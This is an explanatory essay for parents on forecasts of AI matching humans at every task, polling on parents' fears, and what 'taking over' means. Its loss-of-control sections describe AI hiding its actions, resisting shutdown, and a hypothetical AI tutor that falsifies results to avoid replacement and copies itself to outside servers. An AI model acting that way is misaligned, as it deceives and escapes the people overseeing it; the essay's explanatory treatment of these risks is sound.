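# Whether AI will match humans at every task, and parents' fear of letting the robots take over

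## What it means to match humans at every task, and what it means to take over

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as writing, diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. For most of the field's history, each system did one job. General-purpose systems now take on many kinds of work, and many AI researchers expect that machines will eventually do every task at least as well as people, including tasks that call for warmth and tact.

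Parents often hear the forecast that AI will match humans at every task as a warning that robots will take over. The forecast is only about ability, while the warning is also about whom children will spend their days with, whether there will be work for them, and who will be in charge. The warning therefore combines three questions, and answering one settles little about the other two: what AI can do, what people choose to hand over to it, and whether they can take back control.

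### Matching people at one task, and at all of them

Human parity means that an AI system does a given task at least as well as a competent person. Parity is judged separately for each task, so a system may reach it in marking spelling tests but fall well short in calming an upset six-year-old.

Parity is also a claim about results, which matters when a task involves feelings. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone feels, while affective empathy is feeling something in response. An observer can score a machine on cognitive empathy by checking whether it names the right emotion, but that score can't show whether the machine feels anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, takes a similar approach to "theory of mind", the ability to infer people's beliefs and motives. It defines this ability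 by a system's observable outputs and makes no assumption about whether the system has experiences.

Forecasters usually ask about parity across far more than one task. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their main measure was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A single task that machines cannot do better and more cheaply is enough to rule out HLMI. A machine that needs a person to check its work does not qualify, and neither does a robot nurse that outperforms a human nurse but costs ten times as much.

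In their survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any human juror and still not be accepted, because part of the point of a jury is that people sit on it. They also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Elsewhere in the survey, for single tasks such as folding laundry, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, and respondents had to ignore whether it would.

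These instructions set aside much of what parents care about. When a child in a school play looks for her father in the audience, it would be odd to ask whether a machine could do his job better and more cheaply. A researcher can consistently expect HLMI within twenty years and think that no machine will ever replace a grandmother. The instructions leave unclear which tasks to exclude, since their only example is the jury. One respondent may have treated comforting a child as a skill that machines will master, while another excluded it because the child wants a person. The published forecasts mix both readings. They also date only when such a machine would be feasible, which does not predict when a nursery would first buy one, or whether any would.

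The other survey term, full automation of labour (FAOL), refers to the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". Grace and colleagues call an occupation fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The same two instructions apply, including the example of the jury member. Under the definition, "machines could be built" for any occupation, so a world with FAOL might still have a human teacher in every classroom.

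As a group, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. The researchers find this gap surprising, since occupations seem to consist of tasks. One explanation they offer is that some respondents took FAOL to require adoption, contrary to the question's wording.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, also read it that way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, writing that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This is wrong as a description of the survey question, though it may be a correct guess about what some respondents had in mind, and nobody knows how many. The difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about a child's prospects, because RAND's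 reading makes 2116 a forecast of when machines will have taken over every job, while the survey asked only when they could.

HLMI also has an older and weaker sense. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. "Most professions" is much less demanding than "every task", the phrase used in the survey of 352 machine-learning researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017). Sarma and colleagues at one point mistakenly attribute the older wording to Grace and colleagues. The two senses are easy to confuse, which is a reason to check which one a forecast uses.

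### AGI and superintelligence

News reports more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and they count physical tasks separately. Their definition therefore doesn't require AGI to be able to bathe a baby, whereas HLMI includes that task. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, a standard that gives little weight to unpaid parenting.

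Sarma and colleagues also list several rival definitions. One compares AI with the best human professionals instead of typical ones. Another borrows from psychological testing, splits intelligence into ten domains and gives AI systems a percentage score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Others depend on whether a system can pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods, or can automate AI research. A system might do most paid work and so count as AGI in the economic sense, yet lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. A forecast of "AGI in five years" therefore means little unless it specifies which definition it uses.

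Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The usual source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who tentatively defined it as an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom repeat this definition.

In the United States, "super intelligence" has recently gained a second, official use. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that White House initiatives under the new name include a competition for children. An American parent who gets a letter from school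 about "super intelligence" may therefore be reading about an ordinary chatbot.

All these levels of ability are capability thresholds. AI developers use narrower ones in their safety frameworks, in which they commit to adding safeguards once a model reaches a set level at something dangerous, such as helping with cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Developers use narrower thresholds because a system can be dangerous in one field long before it matches people in all of them.

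### From ability to use

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from ability to consequences into three stages. Capability is reached when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate that ability. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right.

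It is hard to say how long the gaps last. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT, which needed no new wiring, had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might shorten the gaps further by helping with its own deployment. People also don't always wait for a technology to match humans before they adopt it. A family may well use a homework helper that is worse than a teacher because it is free and available at nine in the evening.

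Control is a separate question that can come up at any stage. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. A laboratory could lose control of a system that nobody outside has ever used, and a country could rebuild its schools around AI while keeping the ability to turn it off.

### Losing control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, according to the glossary of Bengio and colleagues. Their main text uses a slightly stricter definition, in which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". Both definitions cover only systems that nobody controls. A mother who cannot get a chatbot to stop flattering her son has a real problem, but it is not loss of control in this sense while the company behind the chatbot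 can still change it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code as referring to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That could include a single model that its operators can steer only some of the time.

Researchers distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems work against human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive form, people stop exercising control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, describes two ways this could happen. People may delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly.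 Or they may trust the systems so much that they stop checking them unless required to. Competition makes both more likely, because a company or government may delegate more than it would like to keep up with a rival. Gradual disempowerment is a society-wide version in which people slowly lose influence because AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI seizing power.

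Active loss of control can start with a person who instructs a system to resist interference, out of malice or conviction. The *International AI Safety Report* quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who holds that "we should not resist succession" by AI. The more common concern is a failure of alignment, which is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. Different people can intend different things. An AI tutor that suits a maker who wants long sessions may be badly aligned with a parent who wants an early bedtime.

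Research has concentrated on the active form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on power-seeking systems, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That priority seems reasonable, but it means the passive form has had limited study, even though it is much closer to the decisions that schools and families make.

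### Three meanings of "let the robots take over"

Müller and Bostrom recount a poll from the early 1970s that asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. But the everyday phrase "let the robots take over" has no agreed definition, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

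One meaning of "take over" is replacement, in which machines fill the places that people hold in children's lives, as friend, babysitter, teacher or comforter. AI companions are chatbots, toys or robots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Bengio and colleagues define them more narrowly, as systems designed to simulate personal relationships, but they also cite research in which people unintentionally became attached to systems they were using for work. Parents may therefore learn more from how a child uses a product than from what it was designed to do. Replacement can happen even if AI doesn't match humans and people keep control of it, as when a child spends every evening with a mediocre chatbot that her parents could easily delete.

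Another is handover, in which people give work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper, better or less trouble. Fears about children's job prospects belong here, as does the recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who according to Giella urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. A handover starts with a choice, though a family may have little choice if its school and employers have already made theirs. It becomes passive loss of control only if people can no longer reverse it.

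Another kind of takeover is seizure, or active loss of control, in which AI takes control against human will, as in films. The word "let" fits this poorly, except in the sense that somebody has to build the system and give it access to things that matter.

When people confuse the three, they respond to the wrong worry. An engineer's assurance that the off switch works won't comfort a father who worries that his son prefers a chatbot to friends.

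### An AI tutor, stage by stage

Suppose a company builds an AI tutor, and careful trials find that pupils learn more mathematics from it in a year than they do from competent teachers. The tutor's capability at teaching mathematics has passed human parity, but it is still far from HLMI because it cannot supervise lunch or break up a fight. The comparison may also miss whatever a child gains from knowing that an adult she admires is pleased with her, though a respondent following the survey's instructions could reasonably leave that out.

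At this point nothing has changed in any school. An education ministry may refuse to approve the tutor, or schools may buy it for homework only. Parents may object to it in the classroom and then pay for it at home. Deployment depends on money, law and taste as well as test scores, so a worse but free tutor could spread faster than the good one.

If most schools do adopt it, the effects go beyond mathematics. Districts hire fewer teachers, fewer students train for the profession, and children get used to asking a machine first. Bengio and colleagues single out education as a field where long-term effects matter, because early interactions with AI may influence how children's skills and habits develop. They also warn that it is hard to tell a brief adjustment from a lasting change. The remaining teachers might lose some of their skills too. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians'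 ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Teaching may not follow the same pattern, but a school would want to know whether it does before letting staff go.

A head teacher who still has mathematics teachers can cancel the AI tutor's contract on Friday and have a human take the class on Monday. Cancelling is harder if those teachers have left, the lesson plans exist only inside the tutor, and nobody on the staff can judge its reports on individual pupils. The head still has every right to cancel, but doing so would leave the school with no mathematics lessons. This is serious dependence, but it is not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because the company or the ministry can alter the tutor. It would become passive loss of control if schools everywhere were in the same position and nobody, including the company, could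 correct the tutors' decisions except at enormous cost.

In the active version, the tutor would send the head false results to avoid being replaced, or copy itself to servers its maker does not run. Some of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant to loss of control are ones any good teacher needs, such as inferring what people believe and persuading them. Others, such as disabling monitoring or maintaining copies of itself, would not help the tutor teach fractions.

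## What parents and the public expect and fear

Most Americans expect AI to equal or beat professionals at some kinds of work within ten years, but far fewer expect this for work that involves feelings or moral judgment. The polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 adult US citizens that August how capable AI would be "a decade from now" at 22 tasks, compared with people who do them professionally. The table below combines the answers "about equal", "somewhat better" and "much better" for seven of those tasks.

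| Task | At least equal now | At least equal in ten years | Worse in ten years | Not sure about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 65% | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Creating software | 53% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 41% | 55% | 32% | 14% |
| Driving cars | 31% | 46% | 42% | 11% |
| Conducting therapy | 25% | 35% | 51% | 14% |
| Judging court cases | not asked | 32% | 54% | 14% |
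| Making complex ethical decisions | not asked | 26% | 58% | 15% |

Respondents expected AI to get better at therapy. The share who rated it at least equal to a therapist was ten percentage points higher for the future than for the present, almost the same rise as for translation. They seem to think AI is further behind at therapy than at translation, and half doubt it will catch up within ten years.

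These opinions are mostly based on little direct experience, since 51% of the sample used AI tools less than once a month or never. YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with paid professionals, not with parents.

Americans' answers about AI therapists depend on whether they are asked about the AI's expected ability, their own comfort or what they would permit. While 35% expected AI to match therapists within ten years, only 21% told YouGov they would be comfortable using an AI therapist on a phone instead of seeing someone in person. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked what role AI should play in mental health support. About 36% said none and 45% saw at least some role, according to Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in September 2025.

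By July 2026 Americans were split on whether AI already thinks better than the average person. In a YouGov poll, 33% said it thinks better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. The gap between better and worse is too small to mean much, given the poll's four-point margin of error. Respondents rated AI higher on factual questions (44% said better than people, 18% worse) than on questions that require creativity (25% better, 37% worse). They put it far ahead of the average toddler and primary school pupil, but about level with the average college professor. People who used AI a lot rated it more highly.

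Many people expected machines to overtake humans before today's chatbots existed. In a British YouGov poll from when Alexa and Siri were the familiar examples, 21% thought robots had already surpassed human intelligence and another 38% thought they would. Respondents were more divided about robots' emotional ability. Only 6% thought robots could already form relationships with humans, 28% thought they would be able to in future, and 45% said they never would. Among those aged 18 to 24, 45% expected robots to develop this ability, and some of those respondents will have children by now.

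The word "robot" makes such polls hard to interpret. Six in ten of the British respondents counted driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners as robots, while only half counted Alexa or Siri. YouGov has also asked around 1,000 American adults about robot intelligence twice a year since January 2021. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) shows that respondents who think this has already happened must agree that "most robots" are now more intelligent than humans. Someone who is impressed by a chatbot but also counts vacuum cleaners as robots would have reason to hesitate.

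### What the public fears

AI experts are more likely than the public to think AI will do people good. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts for reports that Yam discussed with Wiblin. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Asked about how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect. The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, still well below the experts' 84%.

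People can believe that AI will become extremely capable and still expect to be worse off because of it. Only 21% said people were making too big a deal of AI, while 36% said they were making too little of it.

Public concern about AI rose once, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed through three further years of rapid progress. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the complete series. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in December 2022 and 52% by early August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since, including in June 2026. Accounts of public opinion often describe concern as rising and cite Pew's figures of 37% in 2021 and 50% in 2025, though Pew changed the wording after 2021. Expectations about work did get worse over part of that time. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the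 United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

When Pew asked people to describe the risks of AI in their own words, 27% of those who were concerned said it would weaken human abilities and social connections, the most common worry. When Pew asked about these effects directly, 53% of adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

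Elon University's poll of 1,005 American adults in July 2025 found similar views about 12 human traits. For social and emotional intelligence, 55% expected AI's effect by 2035 to be more negative than positive, and 9% expected the reverse. For empathy and moral judgment, the figures were 49% and 8%. Lee Rainie, who directs the project, pointed out that this conflicts with the familiar reassurance that soft skills will keep people valuable once machines can do the rest, since many respondents expected those skills to decline. But when asked about "the essence of being human" as a whole, the largest group of respondents (41%) said changes for better and worse would roughly balance.

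People report much milder effects on themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. About one in five said chatbots help their creativity, and 11% said chatbots hurt it. The most common answer about relationships was that chatbots make no difference. Perhaps people think others are more vulnerable than they are, or expect the damage to come later. They may also be thinking of children, who have not yet learned the skills that adults might lose.

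A schoolteacher who answered Pew's open question worried that children would hand difficult things to AI and never feel "the struggle of what real learning is". Yam, who is a parent, said the answer left her feeling a little chastened. Wiblin said working with AI for hours a day had made him feel more capable, so the public's fear of disempowerment hadn't resonated with him. The fear made more sense to him when he pictured his own child at six or seven, always able to get a better result from a machine than from trying.

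### Which takeover parents have in mind

Parents' fears cover all three meanings of "take over": AI could replace people in children's lives, be handed work and decisions, or seize control. The evidence on how common each fear is varies a lot in quality.

Parents' fear of replacement comes through most clearly in interviews. For *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten American parents with at least one child aged 4 to 15 about a chatbot that could join in make-believe. Nine feared that it could weaken children's ties with their parents or other people, especially if a child became attached to it. Eight worried that AI might take the place of important people in a child's life. One wanted to avoid having the robot as a best friend. Another, who said "You're never gonna have a conflict with your AI robot,"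 thought a child would learn little from a playmate that never disagrees.

The same parents also saw the appeal of AI as a playmate. Seven imagined it as relief for tired adults, and four of them wanted it to keep a child busy while they did something else. One thought it would be better than putting on YouTube. Several admitted that pretend play is hard work for an adult, and half of the group thought AI might help them play with their children more. Some also thought children who find socialising difficult could use it to practise a conversation, or even a quarrel, before meeting other children. But the parents worried about the same qualities that made AI attractive as a playmate, such as answering readily and taking on any character.

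Ten interviews are too few to show how common these worries are. Nine of the ten participants had graduate or professional degrees, seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, and two worked on AI research or AI ethics. Oh and colleagues recruited them partly through personal contacts and showed them storyboards based on risks from earlier research, which may have prompted some of the worries. The closest figure from a large sample comes from Pew, which found that 50% of respondents expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships. But Pew asked about people's social abilities in general, and a parent might worry about a chatbot taking a grandmother's place without expecting anyone's social skills to suffer.

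The fear of letting AI take over has the best polling data, mostly because pollsters often ask about jobs. In October 2025 the family policy organisation Capita and YouGov surveyed parents of children under 12. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports that 44% expected AI to reduce their family's long-term financial security, 19% expected it to increase it, and 38% expected no meaningful change. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one, but a majority did not expect to be worse off. Capita gives no sample size, which makes the results for smaller subgroups hard to judge. The question was about the family's finances, so the answers give little direct evidence of what parents expect for their children's careers.

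Parents' fears also did not closely follow their exposure to AI. Research that Capita cites suggests AI may affect office work in large cities more, yet 25% of parents in cities expected a gain, compared with 12% in towns. Graduates were more pessimistic than parents with a high school education or less (48% against 39%), which fits that research.

People also worry about handing decisions over to AI. In Pew's 2025 comparison, 51% of experts were willing to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. About 60% of the public thought AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Wiblin wondered whether they objected to officials using AI at all or only to AI having the final say. The survey question did not distinguish between the two.

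Fear that AI will seize control is harder to find in the surveys. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology first comes to mind at the mention of AI, about one in ten adults named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, while three in ten named chatbots. Someone may think of a killer robot without fearing one, so these answers don't measure fear. A notable share of people also mentioned films like *The Terminator* when Pew asked an open question about AI's risks.

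Loss of control was the next major concern in those answers. By this, people often meant that society would be too slow to regulate AI, or that they could no longer tell what was real, rather than that an AI would escape its makers. A parent who says that "nobody is in control of this" may only be complaining about a government. Of the three fears, handover appears to have been the most widespread before September 2026 and seizure the least often voiced, although none of these pollsters asked parents directly whether they feared that AI would take control by force.

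### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Coxon previously worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. According to the post, executives expressed fear in private but used calmer words with the press. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

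The post had drawn more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It became far more controversial when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with it. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote something similar. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before.

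Many people saw Hubinger's reply as a publicity blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon's post had denied that it was a marketing stunt. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the atmosphere inside the laboratories.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that people had said the same thing before in one form or another, yet Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the same week how most people find AI modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many of those who build it worry that it could destroy humanity. This gap may partly explain the warning's reach, since people who had mainly used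 AI for help with emails could be surprised to learn that its makers were frightened.

*Parents confront a new fear*, a report for CNN (Shammas, 2026), describes how Molly Kinder was scrolling through warnings about AI on the walk home from school in Washington when she stopped. She had just hugged her 4-year-old goodbye a block away. Kinder, who has three children, left the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation, to start a group concerned with AI's effects on jobs. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she told CNN.

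Kinder's story shows that even someone who has spent years thinking about what people hand over to AI can come to fear that it will seize control. But she is only one parent, and an unusually well-informed one. The Pew and YouGov surveys described here all date from before September, so they cannot show how many other parents reacted as she did, or whether the fear lasted.

Some coverage also pushed back against the gloom. In *Time*, Karnal and Kreiter's *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* (2026) argued that people could focus so much on what might go wrong that they would miss what was starting to go right. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Bengio and colleagues had judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who takes the danger seriously, as saying that anyone who puts a number on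 it is "really just making a wild guess". Parents can reasonably take some comfort from the judgment about existing systems, but Hinton's remark gives no reason to think the danger is small.

Julia Wise wrote about much the same worry before it became news, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, an essay that was online by February 2024. She thinks the world is very likely to change a great deal within her children's lifetimes, but is far less sure when. She points out that in 1750 it would have been premature to stop teaching a child shoemaking or blacksmithing, because factories and steam engines took a while to replace the older trades. She also recalls that many groups in history wrongly believed the world was about to end. She does not want to be a "crackpot" who wrongly expects a strange future and leaves her children unprepared for ordinary life.

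Wise still worries despite the uncertainty. She asks whether it is fair to have children at all, and compares her question to one a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s, which was whether they should have a child despite the risk of nuclear war. But her shoemaking example distinguishes the arrival of a technology from its effect on ordinary lives, a distinction that a post about the end of the decade leaves out. A parent who expects AI to transform work, but doesn't know whether that will take five years or forty, still has a reason to teach a child to read, save money and get on with people.

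### Parents are more hopeful than other adults

In two surveys in spring 2026, YouGov found that parents of children under 18 were consistently more positive about AI than other adults. Among parents, 44% expected AI to have a good effect on their own lives, compared with 27% of other adults. Parents were also more likely to feel hopeful (34% against 21%) and excited (28% against 13%) about advances in AI. And 30% of parents said it was a good idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, compared with 13% of other adults.

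Parents were more positive than others, but not positive overall. More parents thought letting children use AI was a bad idea (42%) than a good one. Likewise, 37% thought AI would worsen the education of children born this year, while 30% thought it would improve it. Parents were split on whether to ask AI for parenting advice, with 37% in favour and 40% against.

Age may explain the difference better than having children does, since parents of minors tend to be younger than other adults and younger adults use AI more. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 43% of people aged 30 to 44 expected AI to have a good effect on their own lives, close to the 44% of parents in 2026, compared with 25% of those over 65. A fair test would compare parents with childless people of the same age, but YouGov's report does not. Experience with AI could still play a part, since half of the parents had used it for health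 advice and a third for help with homework.

Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm both society and themselves, even though they use it more.

Fathers were twice as likely as mothers to expect AI to help parenting more than harm it (24% against 12%). The gap was similar in Capita's survey of parents of younger children, where 26% of fathers and 13% of mothers expected AI to improve their family's finances.

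### How wording and samples move the numbers

In YouGov's 2026 data, 44% of parents expect AI to improve their lives, and in Capita's survey, coincidentally, the same share expect it to make their families less secure. The two findings are compatible because one question was about life in general and the other about money. A father who likes having AI help with fractions may also think it will take his job. The surveys also took place about six months apart and covered parents of children of different ages.

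Small changes to the available answers also affect results. In August 2025, YouGov asked about AI's effect on society and offered "neither positive nor negative" as the middle answer. 16% chose it, and 45% said negative. Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years and offered "equally positive and negative" instead. About three in ten chose it, and 40% said negative. Many people who see both good and bad in AI would not pick "neither", so YouGov's wording pushes them towards answering positive or negative. The five-point difference therefore does not show that opinion changed between the two polls.

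YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to answer surveys online. It weights their answers by age, gender, race, education and voting history to make the sample resemble the adult population. Weighting can correct for too few older people, but not for unmeasured traits. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, the polls will make the country look keener on AI than it is. This bias might be small, but YouGov's published margin of error does not include it. Pew's panel has the advantage of reaching some people offline. Pew interviews some members by telephone and for years gave tablets and data plans to those without home internet.

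Parents are also only part of each sample. YouGov's margin of error of about four points applies to the full sample of roughly 1,100 people. If a quarter of them had children under 18, that would be about 275 parents, with a margin of around six points before allowing for weighting, and more than eight for mothers or fathers alone. The 17-point gap between parents and other adults on AI's effect on their own lives is still larger than sampling error would be likely to produce. The 12-point gap between fathers and mothers would only just be, but it is more believable because Capita's separate survey found a difference in the same direction.

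### Paying for something they distrust

What parents say about AI is also a poor guide to what they will buy. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* describes an experiment that the economist Alex Imas and colleagues ran with about 2,000 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and Britain. All of the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. One group also read about a field experiment in which access to AI for learning lowered high-school students' quantitative reasoning scores by nearly 20% on a later test without it. The researchers then asked each parent how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in the region used AI.

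For every ten-point rise in the percentage of other teenagers using AI, parents offered $1.83 more for it. They would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, if 80% of other teenagers used it than if 20% did. Reading about the harm made parents far more likely to believe that AI could damage thinking skills and more likely to support banning it in schools, but it did not make them less willing to pay for AI.

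The researchers call this a rat race, in which each family buys because others do. Parents' explanations only partly fit that account. Among those who supported a ban but let their child use AI anyway, just 20% said they feared the child would fall behind. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their child in the short run even though it might do harm later. The stronger evidence for social pressure is that the offers rose with other teenagers' use, but the situations were imagined, so real spending may differ.

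Fear of falling behind can therefore conflict with the fear of replacement or lost skills, even in the same parent. A mother who keeps her son off AI while his classmates use it may feel that he alone is at a disadvantage. Imas and his colleagues doubt that warning parents about the risks will change much, and suggest that schools or groups of families decide together how children should use AI.

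## The case for and against machines matching every human ability

Someone who says a machine will never match a mother at comforting her child could mean several things. They may think no machine could do it, perhaps because it has no arms to hold the child. They may think a machine could do it but that it wouldn't count, because the machine wouldn't actually care about the child. Or they may be predicting that families will want a person anyway.

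Forecasts of human parity are about results, so only the claim that machines can't do a task contradicts them. Most of the well-known arguments against parity are instead about whether the performance counts. These arguments can be right even if the forecasts are, and they may matter more to parents.

### The brain as a physical system

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, argued in a speech at the University of Toronto that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes his conclusion that AI will do all the things people can do, "Not just some of them, but all of them."

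The philosopher David Chalmers had already spelled out the steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to physical laws.
2. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. An emulation that behaves like a human brain would be AI of at least human level.

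It follows that human-level AI will arrive unless something stops people from using their ability to build it. Chalmers says disasters, deliberate prevention or unwillingness could stop them. He supports the first step by pointing out that every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and the second by arguing that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes. He allows "before long" to mean within centuries.

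Critics have attacked each step. John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal logic, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that the artificial system needn't be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers might build something that uses them too.

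John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation could behave just like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. This strengthens the argument as a claim about ability but narrows what it shows. A machine that behaved exactly like a devoted grandfather would satisfy the third step whether or not it was devoted to anyone.

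An essay in The New Atlantis raises a more practical difficulty: nobody can build an emulation without knowing which physical properties of the brain a simulation can leave out. Simulating every atom would avoid the question but take an absurd amount of computing power. Today's chatbots are also not copies of brains, so the emulation argument is best read as showing that a physical system can have every human ability, because people are such systems. It gives no reason to think that present methods will produce a machine with all those abilities, and it doesn't indicate when one might exist. Anyone who rejects even this modest claim probably has to hold that the mind depends on something non-physical, and Chalmers thinks this may be the most important resistance left.

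### Turing and the shrinking list

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed some of the things that many people said machines would never do. They included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, making someone fall in love with them, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

Turing's general reply to the claims about kindness and love is that people seldom offer any support for them. They have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow job, and they conclude that machines must always be like that. Turing compares them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thinks many of the apparent limits came only from how little early machines could store.

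Turing also suspected that many of these claims were really about consciousness. A year earlier, Professor Jefferson had said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "be warmed by flattery", rather than merely signal such feelings. Turing answered that on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, asking why it chose "a summer's day" and not a spring one. He doubted that Jefferson would call consistently good answers an easy trick.

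Alan Turing conceded that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream, though it sounds frivolous, makes it harder for a machine and a person to be friends in the way that two people are.

The list has shrunk since then. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is a leading sceptic about humanoid robots, but in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he agrees that machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. He found the change "head spinning" because language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world everyone had expected them to need.

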